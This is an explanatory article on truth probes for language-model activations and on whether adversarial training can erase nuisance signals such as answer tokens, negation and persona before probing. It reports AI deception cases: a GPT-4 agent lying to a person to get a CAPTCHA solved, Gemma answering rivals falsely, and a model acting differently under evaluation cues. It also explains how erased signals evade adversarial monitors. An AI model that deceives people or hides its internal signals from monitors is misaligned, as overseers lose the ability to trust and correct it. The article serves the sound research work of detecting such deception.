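# Can adversarial training reliably erase nuisance signals before probing a model's beliefs?

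## What is a truth probe, and which other signals can it pick up?

A truth probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal state to predict whether a statement or an answer is true. Researchers build these probes because language models sometimes output falsehoods that they seem able to recognise as false. But a classifier learns whatever separates its training examples. If most of the true answers in a training set happen to be "Yes", a probe can score well by detecting only "Yes". A nuisance signal is information that a probe could use in place of the property it was built to detect.

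Some researchers try to erase the nuisance signal from the model's internal state before training the probe. Adversarial training does this with two networks, an encoder and an adversary. The encoder rewrites the internal state, the adversary learns to predict the nuisance signal from the result, and the encoder learns to make that prediction fail. Linear erasure instead computes an edit directly from the data. With either method, it is hard to say what counts as "erased" without knowing how a probe works and which signals it might pick up.

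### Activations, probes and AUROC

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a vector of numbers, and a stack of layers updates that vector, mixing in information from earlier tokens. The vector at one layer and one token position is called an activation. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) mainly examines Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers and activations with 4,096 entries each. Information flows only forward through the text, so researchers often read the activation at the last token of a statement, which can contain information from everything before it.

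Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes the general method: take a model that has finished training, collect its activations on labelled examples, and train a separate classifier to predict the label from them. The model itself stays fixed. The usual choice of classifier is logistic regression. For an activation $h$ it computes

$$p(\text{true}\mid h)=\sigma(w\cdot h+b),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

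and training adjusts the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ until these probabilities fit the labels. This is a linear probe, because the score $w\cdot h+b$ is a weighted sum of the activation's entries. The vector $w$ points in some direction in activation space, which people then refer to as a truth direction. A cruder recipe skips the fitting and sets $w=\mu^{+}-\mu^{-}$, the mean activation of the true statements minus the mean activation of the false ones.

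Most papers score probes by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the probe gives a random true example a higher score than a random false one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Below 0.5, the probe tends to rank false examples above true ones. Flipping the probe's sign turns an AUROC of $x$ into $1-x$, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.02 has picked up strong information about truth and would score 0.98 with its sign flipped.

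### Why look inside at all?

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 described an agent that got a person to solve a CAPTCHA for it by claiming to have a vision impairment. The agent had written in its private scratchpad that it should not reveal it was a robot. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) cites this case as a reason to want methods for determining whether a model believes a statement is true. Anyone who read the scratchpad could tell that the agent was lying, but a probe is meant for cases where the text contains no such evidence.

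Researchers can test what people believe by, for example, offering bets or paying for accurate forecasts. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that a language model cannot collect the money and may not care about it. But researchers can see every number inside the model. Herrmann and Levinstein compare using a probe to trying to tell from a brain scan alone whether someone believes the claim they are thinking about.

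There is some reason to expect a truth signal inside a language model. In ordinary text, true statements tend to appear near other true statements, so a model can predict the next word better if it tracks whether the text it is processing is truthful. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer toy model on data with this property. The model first memorised individual facts. Only after much longer training did it learn to separate true from false along a linear boundary, which lowered its prediction error.

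Probes on real models can also transfer between very different topics. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2, using comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and the matching "smaller than" sentences. The probes were then over 95% accurate on statements about what Spanish words mean. The two kinds of statement share few words, so the probes are unlikely to be relying on a simple word cue.

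### Decoding a label is weaker than finding a belief

"Belief" is a convenient word, but it is too strong for what a probe shows. A successful probe shows that a label can be decoded from the activations, not that the model holds the statement true in any richer sense or that the decoded information affects the output. Belinkov stresses that the probe is trained after the model's training has finished, and that its score is computed without reference to the task the model was performing. Belinkov also cites experiments in which a probe learned to predict a linguistic property that was useless for the model's own task because it had the same value in every example of the model's training data.

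Herrmann and Levinstein give four criteria for treating a representation as belief-like, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree. The representation should be accurate where the model ought to know the answer. It should be coherent, giving opposite values to a sentence and its negation and the same value to a paraphrase. The same decoding method should work across subject areas. And the model should use the representation when it produces text. A high AUROC on one dataset is evidence only of accuracy.

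Equally accurate probes can find directions that differ in how strongly they affect the model's judgments. Marks and Tegmark shifted LLaMA-2-13B's activations along different probes' directions while the model judged statements about Spanish words. They scored the effect on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means that the model labels false statements as true as confidently as it does true ones. Two probes trained on the same statements about cities classified statements about equally well, but the logistic-regression direction scored 0.33 and the difference-in-means direction scored 0.85.

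*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) describes a more extreme case, a game in which the prompt contains a secret bit that the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. After reward training, Gemma-2-9B answered every rival falsely. A linear probe still ranked the rival trials by the true bit with an AUROC of 1.000. But adding the probe's direction to the activations, at up to 1.35 times their median length, made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. Jayabahu acknowledges that the probe may only be detecting a retained copy of the prompt text.

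Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, also found a difference between what can be decoded from a model and what the model uses. They steered a Llama model with about eight billion parameters and measured how strongly it preferred correct answers to wrong ones. Steering along directions that encoded truth within a single domain mostly strengthened the preference, while steering along directions that encoded truth across all the domains slightly weakened it. Both effects were small.

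People who work on truth probes mostly acknowledge that the probes may pick up signals other than truth. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, call "belief" an operational shorthand and accept that their probes may track coherence or likelihood instead. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, concede that truthfulness probes may not measure truth.

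von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, define a model's default belief as the stance its ordinary assistant persona takes consistently when it has no incentive to lie. They sample five answers to each question to check this, and discard the questions where the model's answer disagrees with the facts. That is a sensible way to get clean labels. It also makes "what the model believes" and "what is so" the same label on every remaining question, and no score on that data can tell a probe for one from a probe for the other.

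### Signals that travel with truth

A nuisance signal causes probe errors when it correlates with truth in the training data but not in the data the probe is later used on. Five such signals recur in the literature, and they overlap.

Answer-token identity is information about which answer symbol the model gave or is about to give ("Yes" or "No", "A" or "B"), whether or not it is correct. This information is hard to keep out of the activations a probe reads. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) asked models whether their last message was a lie and trained a probe on the activation at the "Yes" or "No" of the reply, where the token is part of the input. With follow-up questions of the opposite polarity, such as whether the answer had been truthful, median balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) went from 0.82 to 0.79. This is weak evidence of how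 much the probe relies on the token, because they trained a new probe for each wording, and a new probe can learn the opposite meaning for "Yes".

Reading the activation just before the answer doesn't solve the problem. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) recommends that position, on the grounds that later activations mix what the model knows with what it has already said. But as the same paper notes, the final-layer activation there is, up to a linear map, the list of scores that the model assigns to every possible next token. If $u_{\text{Yes}}$ and $u_{\text{No}}$ are the rows of that map for the two answers, and the map has no offsets, then

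$$\log P(\text{Yes})-\log P(\text{No})=(u_{\text{Yes}}-u_{\text{No}})\cdot h .$$

The right-hand side has exactly the form of a linear probe, so a linear classifier can always read the answer the model is about to give from the last layer.

Negation causes a different error in probes. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on affirmative sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" and found near-perfect performance from layer 4 onwards. On negated sentences like "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the same probes had an AUROC close to 0 at layers 4 to 10 and recovered only in the middle layers. A plausible explanation, which Marks and Tegmark had suggested for similar results, is that activations at layers 4 to 10 represent how closely two names are associated. A close association indicates that an affirmative sentence is true, but that a negated one is false.

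Response likelihood, the probability a model assigns to a piece of text, behaves much like association. In Marks and Tegmark's data, the log-probability LLaMA-2-70B assigned to statements about cities had a correlation with truth of 0.85 when the statements were affirmative and −0.63 when they were negated. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model's most probable country is France, which makes the statement false.

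Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, made true and false statements less like ordinary text by adding typos, translating them or inverting their word order. The more improbable the text became, the worse their probes separated true from false. They retrained the probes on the altered text each time, so the decline doesn't come only from testing probes on unfamiliar data, and the signal itself seems to get weaker.

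A truth probe can also pick up compliance with instructions, because the true answers in its training set are often also the compliant ones. Von Klinski and colleagues separate the two with a contrived prompt that asks for 7+6 with the answer in square brackets. They then compare "(13)", which is true but non-compliant, with "[11]", which is false but compliant. They report that many existing probes track compliance or likelihood when these conflict with truth.

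The last of the five signals is persona. A model playing Aristotle will deny that the Earth orbits the Sun, and a probe might follow either Aristotle's view or the default assistant's. Sturgeon and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 300 in-character answers for each of 15 historical personas. The models identified as the character 98% of the time, but the probe's scores for falsehoods the character would have endorsed moved only 5% of the way from the average score for false statements to the average for true ones. So at least some probes mostly follow the default assistant's view, though the caveat about likelihood applies here too.

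### A Yes/No example

A small model of the answer-token case makes the later arguments easier to check. Take yes/no questions, and code each variable as +1 or −1. Let $a$ be the answer given, with "Yes" as +1. Let $q$ be the correct answer to the question, coded the same way. Let $t$ be +1 if the given answer is true and −1 if it is false. An answer is true exactly when it matches the correct one, so

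$$t=a\,q .$$

| Question | Correct answer $q$ | Given answer $a$ | Truth $t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Paris in France? | Yes (+1) | Yes (+1) | +1 |
| Is Paris in France? | Yes (+1) | No (−1) | −1 |
| Is Paris in Spain? | No (−1) | Yes (+1) | −1 |
| Is Paris in Spain? | No (−1) | No (−1) | +1 |

If the four cases are equally common, each variable averages zero, and so does each product of two of them. For instance, $E[a\,t]=E[a\cdot a\,q]=E[q]=0$, because $a^2=1$. So $a$, $q$ and $t$ are pairwise uncorrelated, and because each takes only two values, each pair is also independent, so a "Yes" answer is as likely to be true as false. But any two of the variables determine the third, since $t=aq$, $q=at$ and $a=qt$.

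The balance is easily lost. Suppose a researcher completes every question with both "Yes" and "No", as label-free methods such as contrast-consistent search (CCS) do to build contrast pairs, but "Yes" is correct for 80% of the questions. Then $E[a\,t]=E[q]=0.6$, and a probe that reads only the token is right 80% of the time.

The example also shows a limit of linear probes. Suppose the activations encoded only $a$ and $q$, each along its own direction. A linear score $c_0+c_1a+c_2q$ would have to be positive in the first and last rows of the table, which forces $c_0>0$, and negative in the middle two, which forces $c_0<0$. No such score exists, and in balanced data the AUROC of any linear score is exactly 0.5. Truth is the exclusive-or of the other two variables, and Jayabahu uses the same fact to argue that a linear probe for the secret bit cannot be combining only the prescribed answer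 and the listener's role. A small neural network could recover $t$ by multiplying $a$ by $q$. If a linear probe can recover $t$ in balanced data, the activations must contain something beyond separate linear copies of $a$ and $q$.

### Three meanings of "erased"

Suppose someone now wants to remove $a$ from the activations and keep $t$. Let $h'$ be the edited activation. At least three results could look like success.

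The weakest form of erasure is that the adversary, the classifier that the encoder trained against, can no longer predict $a$ from $h'$. Suppose an activation has $a$ in one coordinate and $t$ in another, and the adversary uses only the first. If the encoder moves $a$ to a third coordinate, this adversary's accuracy drops to chance, but a new classifier can easily find the signal.

A stronger condition is that every linear classifier fails, including ones that nobody has trained yet. The term for this is linear guardedness: no linear classifier predicts $a$ better than a constant guess, in the sense of achieving a lower expected loss. It holds exactly when the average activation is the same for both answers,

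$$E[h'\mid a=+1]=E[h'\mid a=-1].$$

An edited activation consisting of the pair $(q,t)$ meets this condition in balanced data, since neither coordinate correlates with $a$. But $qt=a$, so any classifier that can multiply the two coordinates can still recover $a$ exactly.

The strongest condition is statistical independence, which means that the whole distribution of $h'$ is the same whichever answer the model gave. The mutual information between $h'$ and $a$ is then zero, and no classifier of any kind can predict $a$ better than chance. In the balanced example, keeping $t$ alone would satisfy this condition but keeping both $t$ and $q$ would not, so an encoder that aims for independence has to discard information about the correct answer as well as the token. A classifier's failure to predict $a$ doesn't establish independence, because a probe's performance is only an estimate of how much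 information is present, as Belinkov explains, and a weak classifier can miss what a better one would find.

If a representation is independent of a nuisance signal, it is also linearly guarded against that signal, and linear guardedness ensures that a linear adversary fails to predict the signal. The converses don't hold. An adversary can fail even when the representation isn't linearly guarded, and a linearly guarded representation can still depend on the signal. Whether erasure can protect a truth probe depends on the differences between these three conditions.

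## How does adversarial training try to erase a signal?

Adversarial training of this kind comes from computer vision, where researchers wanted image classifiers to work on pictures unlike the ones they had labels for. In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, Ganin and Lempitsky (2014) had labelled images of handwritten digits and unlabelled images of digits blended into colour photographs. They trained a network whose internal features predicted the digit but not which collection the image came from. Accuracy on the blended digits rose from 57% to 81%, compared with 99% for a network that had labels for them. The method is called domain-adversarial training because each collection is a "domain".

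The second label doesn't have to be a domain. To prepare activations for a truth probe, a researcher can replace the digit label with truth and the domain label with the nuisance signal. But this use requires removing the nuisance signal more completely, because the probe may learn to use whatever remains of it. Ganin and Lempitsky wanted better accuracy on new images, and making the two collections more alike was enough for that.

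### The objective and the gradient-reversal layer

The method trains three components together. An encoder $f$ turns the activation $h$ into an edited activation $h'=f(h)$. A main classifier $c$ predicts truth, $t$, from $h'$. An adversary $d$ predicts the nuisance signal, $z$, also from $h'$. Both classifiers output probabilities, and the cross-entropy loss of each is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the correct label. Writing $L_t$ for the main classifier's loss and $L_z$ for the adversary's, the objective is

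$$\min_{f,\,c}\;\max_{d}\;\big\{L_t(f,c)-\lambda\,L_z(f,d)\big\}.$$

The adversary's loss has a minus sign in the objective, so maximising over $d$ makes the adversary as accurate as possible. The encoder is trained to keep $L_t$ low and $L_z$ high, and $\lambda$ sets the weight on $L_z$. The goal of training is a saddle point, where neither the adversary nor the encoder and main classifier together can improve their side of the objective while the other side stays fixed.

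Neural networks learn by gradient descent. Backpropagation computes how much a loss would change if each weight changed slightly, working backwards from the output, and each weight then moves a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. With step size $\mu$, Ganin and Lempitsky's updates are

$$f\leftarrow f-\mu\left(\frac{\partial L_t}{\partial f}-\lambda\frac{\partial L_z}{\partial f}\right),\qquad c\leftarrow c-\mu\frac{\partial L_t}{\partial c},\qquad d\leftarrow d-\mu\frac{\partial L_z}{\partial d},$$

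where each letter stands for that component's weights. This is ordinary gradient descent on the sum of the two losses, except for the factor $-\lambda$ in the encoder's update.

The gradient-reversal layer supplies that factor. It sits between the encoder and the adversary and has no weights of its own. On the forward pass it passes $h'$ to the adversary unchanged, and on the backward pass it multiplies the gradient by $-\lambda$ before passing it to the encoder. The adversary therefore learns normally, while the reversed gradient pushes the encoder to increase the adversary's loss. Standard software can then train all three components in one backward pass.

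At the start of training, the adversary is nearly random and its gradients are mostly noise, so Ganin and Lempitsky raise $\lambda$ gradually from 0 towards 1. A longer version of the work, *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015), uses a layer that multiplies gradients by $-1$ and puts $\lambda$ in front of the adversary's loss instead. This also multiplies the adversary's own step by $\lambda$, so the adversary learns nothing while $\lambda=0$.

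### One training step on the Yes/No example

Take the balanced yes/no example again, and suppose the activation is just the pair $h=(a,t)$, the answer given and its truth. The encoder compresses this pair to one number,

$$h'=u\,a+v\,t .$$

The signal to erase is $a$, so the ideal encoder has $u=0$. The main classifier assigns probability $\sigma(m h')$ to "true", and the adversary assigns probability $\sigma(k h')$ to "Yes". Neither has an offset, which keeps the arithmetic short. All four weights $u,v,m,k$ start at 1, with $\lambda=1$ and $\mu=0.1$.

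On the forward pass, $h'$ is 2 for a true "Yes", −2 for a false "No", and 0 for the other two cases. Both classifiers have a loss of 0.410. On the backward pass, the gradients of the truth loss with respect to $u$ and $v$ are $0.190$ and $-0.310$. The gradients of the adversary's loss are $-0.310$ and $0.190$, and the reversal layer flips their signs. The combined gradients are $0.5$ for $u$ and $-0.5$ for $v$. The table compares the resulting step with two alternatives.

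| Training signal reaching the encoder | New $u$ (token) | New $v$ (truth) |
|---|---|---|
| Truth loss only | 0.981 | 1.031 |
| Both losses, without reversal | 1.012 | 1.012 |
| Both losses, with reversal | 0.950 | 1.050 |

The encoder would strengthen the token without the reversal, but with it the token's weight $u$ falls more than twice as far as it does under the truth loss alone. The truth loss lowers $u$ only because the data are balanced, so the token just adds noise to the truth score. In the same step, $m$ and $k$ both rise to about 1.012.

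After this single step, $h'$ is 2.0 for a true "Yes", −0.1 for a false "Yes", 0.1 for a true "No" and −2.0 for a false "No". Its sign now gives the truth of every answer. The adversary, which guesses "Yes" when $h'$ is positive, is right in two cases out of four, so the token is gone as measured by the adversary's accuracy. But the four values are all different, so a classifier with three thresholds can recover the token perfectly. Even a linear classifier gets 75% if it has an offset and guesses "Yes" only when $h'$ is above 1.

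The adversary's loss is more informative than its accuracy here. The loss is 0.435, below the $\ln 2\approx 0.693$ of a constant 50% guess, so the adversary is still extracting some information about $a$. If training continues in small steps, $u$ settles towards 0 and $h'$ approaches a multiple of $t$, which carries no information about $a$.

### Why the ideal version would work

The case for the method in general rests on an identity about cross-entropy. Hold the encoder fixed and let the adversary give the nuisance signal the probabilities $r(z\mid h')$, while the true probabilities are $p(z\mid h')$. The adversary's expected loss splits into two parts:

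$$E[-\log r(z\mid h')]=H(z\mid h')+E\big[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,r)\big].$$

The conditional entropy $H(z\mid h')$ is the average uncertainty about $z$ that remains once $h'$ is known. The second part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the adversary's, is never negative and is zero only if the two agree. So the best possible adversary outputs the true probabilities, and its loss equals $H(z\mid h')$. Roy and Boddeti (2019), in *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations*, prove the same result for an adversary that can output any set of probabilities.

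The mutual information between the signal and the edited activation is

$$I(z;h')=H(z)-H(z\mid h').$$

The encoder can't change $H(z)$, which is fixed by the data. If the adversary is always optimal, raising its loss therefore raises $H(z\mid h')$ and lowers the mutual information between $z$ and $h'$ by the same amount. The loss can't exceed $H(z)$, which is $\ln 2$ for a balanced yes/no signal. At that point the mutual information is zero and $h'$ is independent of $z$, which is the strongest meaning of "erased". *Adversarial Invariant Feature Learning with Accuracy Constraint for Domain Generalization* (2019) rewrites the whole objective in these terms, so that with ideal classifiers the encoder minimises $H(t\mid h')-\lambda H(z\mid h')$. When truth and the signal are independent, both terms can reach their best values together. Otherwise they conflict, and $\lambda$ sets the trade-off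 between them.

This derivation requires an adversary with unlimited capacity, because the adversary must be able to represent $p(z\mid h')$ whatever the encoder does. The adversary must also reach its new optimum after every change to the encoder, and the losses must be averages over the whole population, which in practice means unlimited data. Ganin and Lempitsky likewise treat the adversary's loss as a measure of how different two sets of features are only if the adversary has been trained optimally.

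When these conditions fail, the adversary's loss can underestimate how much information about $z$ remains in $h'$. A real adversary's expected loss is at least $H(z\mid h')$, so $H(z)$ minus that loss is a lower bound on the mutual information, and reducing a lower bound doesn't necessarily reduce the mutual information itself. In the worked example, the adversary's loss after one step implies at least $0.693-0.435=0.258$ units of information about the token, but the true amount is 0.693, the maximum possible. Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018) make this criticism in *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training* and propose minimising an upper bound instead.

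### Why practice falls short of the ideal

An adversary can only detect what its class of classifiers can express. Ganin and colleagues therefore measure the distance between two sets of features relative to a class of classifiers. They estimate it as $2(1-2\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error rate of a classifier from that class trained to tell the sets apart. At 50% error the distance is zero, but only for that class. They advise that the adversary's class should at least contain the main classifier's. Ganin and Lempitsky's analysis requires a stronger adversary that can compute the exclusive-or of any two main classifiers. Such an adversary would detect the token in the pair $(q,t)$ from the yes/no example, which hides it only from linear classifiers.

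Retraining the adversary to its optimum after every encoder update would be slow, and hardly anyone does it. *Domain-Adversarial Neural Networks* (2014) considers this approach but instead updates the adversary and the rest of the network simultaneously, one step at a time, because that is simpler and works well enough in practice. The encoder then only has to defeat the current adversary. It can move the signal to a form the adversary can't yet detect, and move it again once the adversary learns to detect that form.

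The worked example contains a simple version of this chase. When $u$ and $k$ are both near zero, the adversary's loss is roughly $\ln 2-ku/2$, so the adversary raises $k$ at a rate proportional to $u$, while the encoder lowers $u$ at a rate proportional to $k$. On their own, these two rules move $u$ and $k$ in a circle. When $u$ passes through zero and becomes negative, the adversary has to reverse the sign of $k$ as well. In the full example, the remaining terms damp this oscillation. Roy and Boddeti plotted a similar game, with one weight per component and the same four combinations of labels. With the main classifier's weight fixed at zero, the encoder and adversary circled the solution without reaching it.

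Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, give evidence that this problem also occurs outside toy examples. They trained text encoders on tweets while an adversary tried to predict the author's race, gender or age, and the adversary ended near 50% accuracy. After the encoder was finished, they trained a new classifier, called a post-hoc attacker, with the same architecture and training examples as the adversary. It did clearly better on every task. Limited capacity can't explain that gap, so the adversary was probably not at its optimum for the final encoder.

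As with AUROC, flipping the answers turns accuracy below 50% into accuracy above it, and Elazar and Goldberg count the two as equally informative. Accuracy below chance is therefore not a sign of more thorough erasure. A properly retrained adversary wouldn't stay below chance, since it could flip its own answers or fall back on a constant guess. But the objective rewards the encoder for raising the current adversary's loss without limit, even past $H(z)$, where the adversary is confidently wrong. Roy and Boddeti instead train the encoder to make the adversary's output uniform, so the encoder gains nothing from the adversary's confident mistakes. This version converged in their toy game, but it still depends on a good adversary, because a poor one can give uniform output even when other classifiers can recover the signal.

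Pushing the encoder harder to erase the signal can also keep the main classifier from learning its task. With $\lambda=5$ in one of Elazar and Goldberg's setups, and with ten adversaries at once, the main classifier never got above chance. *Discriminator-free adversarial domain adaptation for robust speech classification* (2026) still lists as weaknesses the method's sensitivity to the schedule for $\lambda$ and to the relative capacities of encoder and adversary, and warns that the method can do worse than no adaptation.

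Finite data adds another gap, because the distance has to be estimated from a sample. Ganin and colleagues quote a worst-case guarantee from learning theory that includes a correction for this. For a linear adversary on activations with 4,096 entries, and 10,000 examples of each answer, the correction is about 3.2. The distance can't exceed 2, so the guarantee rules nothing out at this scale. The estimation error is usually much smaller than the worst case, but that has to be checked on examples the encoder never saw.

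### Fine-tune the model, or train a map on frozen activations?

When the goal is to probe a language model, the encoder can be the model itself, with the reversed gradient updating some of its weights. It can also be a separate map applied to frozen activations, which leaves the model unchanged.

In *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) fine-tuned the model for a different purpose, to stop it from behaving differently when a cue in the prompt changes. The fine-tuning trained small add-on matrices in the attention layers of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The adversary, a two-layer network, read the last token's activation after the final layer. In one test, the cue was whether the prompt came with a scientist or a flat-earther persona. On Qwen, the adversary's accuracy fell to about chance at a reversal strength of 0.5, but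 the model kept agreeing with the flat-earther's false claim until the strength reached about 1.0. In other tests, the behaviour changed while the adversary could still read the cue, or the effect came and went as the strength increased. Santos-Grueiro claims only that the cue becomes harder for this type of classifier to extract, and notes that the model could evade the adversary by inverting the signal or re-encoding it nonlinearly.

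The aim there was to change the model's behaviour, but this is a drawback for probing, because a probe on the fine-tuned model reads a different model from the one in question. The problem is especially awkward at the final layer just before the answer, where the activation directly sets the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". An encoder that erased the upcoming answer there would also remove the model's ability to give it. Fine-tuning at an earlier layer avoids this direct conflict, but later layers still need to get the information from somewhere.

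A map on frozen activations avoids these problems. The model's answers don't change, and the original activations remain available for comparison. But the main classifier's truth labels now train the map as well, so the map is part of the probe. Suppose the activations contain only $a$ and the correct answer $q$, each along its own direction. A nonlinear map can multiply them and output $t$. In balanced data, even an ideal adversary can't recover the token from that output, and a linear probe on it scores 100%, but the truth signal the probe detects was computed by the map. Training the map to preserve the activation instead avoids using truth labels. Moyer and colleagues do something similar in their non-adversarial method, where a decoder reconstructs the input from the edited version plus the nuisance label, so the edited version can omit the label without making the reconstruction worse.

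A linear map can't multiply $a$ by $q$, so it is safer for interpreting a probe, but it can still leave the nuisance signal in place. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) analyse a linear map on frozen features with a linear main classifier and a linear adversary. They prove that if the unwanted signal correlates with the main label on the hardest examples, some map that keeps part of the signal gives the adversary the same accuracy as a map that removes it all. The map that keeps part of the signal also separates the main classes by a wider margin, so training can favour it. The theorem assumes that the wanted and unwanted features occupy separate coordinates, which may not hold for real activations, so they also ran experiments in which they fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa. In one, a classifier that detects contradictions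 between sentences initially made little use of negation words such as "nobody" and "never". Adversarial training against those words made it rely on them more.

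## What can a new classifier recover after adversarial training?

A new classifier trained after the encoder is finished, called a post-hoc attacker, usually predicts the supposedly erased signal better than chance. Researchers have found leftover signals in representations of tweets, photographs, medical records and gene-expression data, though the amount varies a lot.

### The tweet experiments

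The warning goes back to Elazar and Goldberg, who wanted text classifiers to ignore who wrote a text, for uses such as credit scoring and hiring. They found no suitable public data for those tasks, so they used Twitter. One main task was to predict whether a tweet was positive or negative, using labels derived from emojis that were then removed from the text. The other was to predict whether a tweet mentioned another user, after removing the mentions. Race was one of the three signals to erase. Its labels came from a corpus that infers race from the author's location and word choice, so they are closely tied to dialect.

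The encoder was an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads a text one token at a time and outputs a single vector. The main classifier and the adversary were small networks with one hidden layer. Each dataset had at least 160,000 training tweets and 10,000 development tweets, balanced so that guessing gives 50% accuracy on every label and the main label doesn't help predict anything about the author. The attacker had the same architecture as the adversary and was trained on the same tweets. Elazar and Goldberg call this the worst case for the attacker, because the encoder was trained to hide the signal in those examples.

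In the experiment on sentiment and race, after 50 passes through the data, the adversary scored 49.0% and the attacker 56.0%. The gap is seven points, or five if the adversary's answers are flipped, which would raise its score to 51%. The other pairs of task and attribute gave similar results.

| Main task | Signal to erase | Attacker, no adversarial training | Attacker, after adversarial training | Share of margin over 50% removed | Main-task accuracy |
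|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 59% | 67.4% → 64.7% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 39% | 81.2% → 81.5% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 16% | 77.5% → 75.6% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 22% | 74.7% → 72.5% |

Adversarial training removed some of the signal. It removed more than half of the attacker's margin for race in the sentiment task, but much less for gender and age.

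The 56.0% for sentiment and race is also the lowest of three estimates. On tweets not used in the adversarial training, the attacker reached 59.7%. When Elazar and Goldberg trained an attacker on 90% of the original training tweets and tested it on the other 10%, it reached 62.2%.

The remaining signal is spread unevenly across tweets, which these averages don't show. Elazar and Goldberg repeated the sentiment and race experiment with ten random seeds and trained an attacker each time. At least nine of the ten attackers agreed on 946 of the development tweets, and they were right about 776 of those, or 82%. A network trained directly to predict race gets 83.9% on the whole dataset, so the erasure seems to have achieved very little for these tweets. A truth probe with the same kind of leftover signal could perform well on average and still make systematic errors on particular statements.

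### Attempts to strengthen the adversary

Elazar and Goldberg tried several repairs, including enlarging the adversary's hidden layer from 300 units to as many as 8,000. For race in the sentiment task, no larger adversary did better than the original. For gender, 8,000 units cut the attacker's accuracy from 8.5 points above 50% to 5.4 points above. For age, 500 units cut the margin from 7.3 points to 4.3, but 5,000 units raised it to 10.2, higher than with no adversarial training.

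Changing $\lambda$, the weight on the reversed gradient, had equally erratic effects. For age, setting it to 5 gave the lowest leakage, 3.2 points, but reduced main-task accuracy by another 3.5 points. For race, setting it to 3 raised leakage from 6.0 points to 10.2. That was the highest leakage of any race setting, yet the adversary scored closest to chance, within 0.1 points, so its score is a poor guide to which setting to use.

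Ensembles worked best overall. With five adversaries that started from different random weights, the margins fell to 4.8 points for race, 4.1 for gender and 5.7 for age. But training became less stable, and the main classifier stayed at chance for the first five passes through the data. Elazar and Goldberg also tried periodically resetting the adversary, giving it a head start, adding layers to it, and using dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. None of these beat the other repairs, and neither did combining methods. Sampling error on 10,000 tweets is about half a point, so even the best result, a margin of 3.2 points, is clearly above chance.

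When race correlated with sentiment in the training data, larger adversaries did worse than the standard one. The standard adversary reduced the attacker's margin from 23.5 points to 10.6, while adversaries with 500 to 8,000 hidden units left it between 13.8 and 19.4.

### Leakage in images, records and gene expression

Song and Shmatikov (2019) ran the same kind of test on seven datasets in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*. Their attacker also had the same architecture as the adversary, and they tested it on new data. The "guessing" column gives the accuracy of always choosing the most common label.

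| Main task | Signal to erase | Guessing | Attacker, ordinary training | Attacker, adversarial training | Main-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortality risk from medical records | Age band | 16.0% | 32.5% | 32.0% | 84.3% → 80.2% |
| Gender from faces (UTKFace) | Race | 42.5% | 62.2% | 53.3% | 90.4% → 90.2% |
| Gender from faces (FaceScrub) | Identity | 1.4% | 33.7% | 30.2% | 98.8% → 97.9% |
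| Indoor or outdoor scene (Places365) | Type of scene | 1.4% | 31.0% | 12.6% | 91.4% → 90.8% |
| Author's age from tweets | Author | 6.9% | 38.5% | 34.3% | 76.2% → 58.0% |
| Score from Yelp reviews | Author | 15.9% | 33.1% | 27.3% | 57.8% → 56.8% |
| Identity from photo albums (PIPA) | Whether two heads come from one photo | 68.5% | 88.0% | 70.0% | 77.3% → 52.0% |

Erasure ranged from almost none (medical records) to almost complete (photo albums), and on the photo albums the main classifier lost 25 points of accuracy. Earlier work reported much less leakage, but as Song and Shmatikov point out, it used logistic regression as the attacker. That is a weaker classifier than the adversary the encoder had already been trained to defeat. Putting more weight on the adversary didn't reliably reduce leakage, and on UTKFace and Yelp it made the attacker more accurate.

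Song and Shmatikov suspect that some of this leakage is unavoidable, because there may be no features that reveal a person's gender without also revealing race or identity. Complete erasure was impossible in some of these datasets. In FaceScrub, for example, each person has one gender label, so a representation that contains any information about gender also contains some about identity. But knowing someone's gender can at most double the accuracy of the best guess at their identity, from 1.4% to 2.8%. The attacker reached 30.2%, so the representation revealed much more about identity than gender alone would.

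On Places365, they also tried the non-adversarial method of Moyer and colleagues, which minimises an upper bound on the mutual information. The attacker's accuracy was then 2.3%, no more than the indoor/outdoor label alone could explain, and main-task accuracy was only one point lower than with adversarial training. So on that dataset, at least, the main task depended little on the information that adversarial training had failed to remove.

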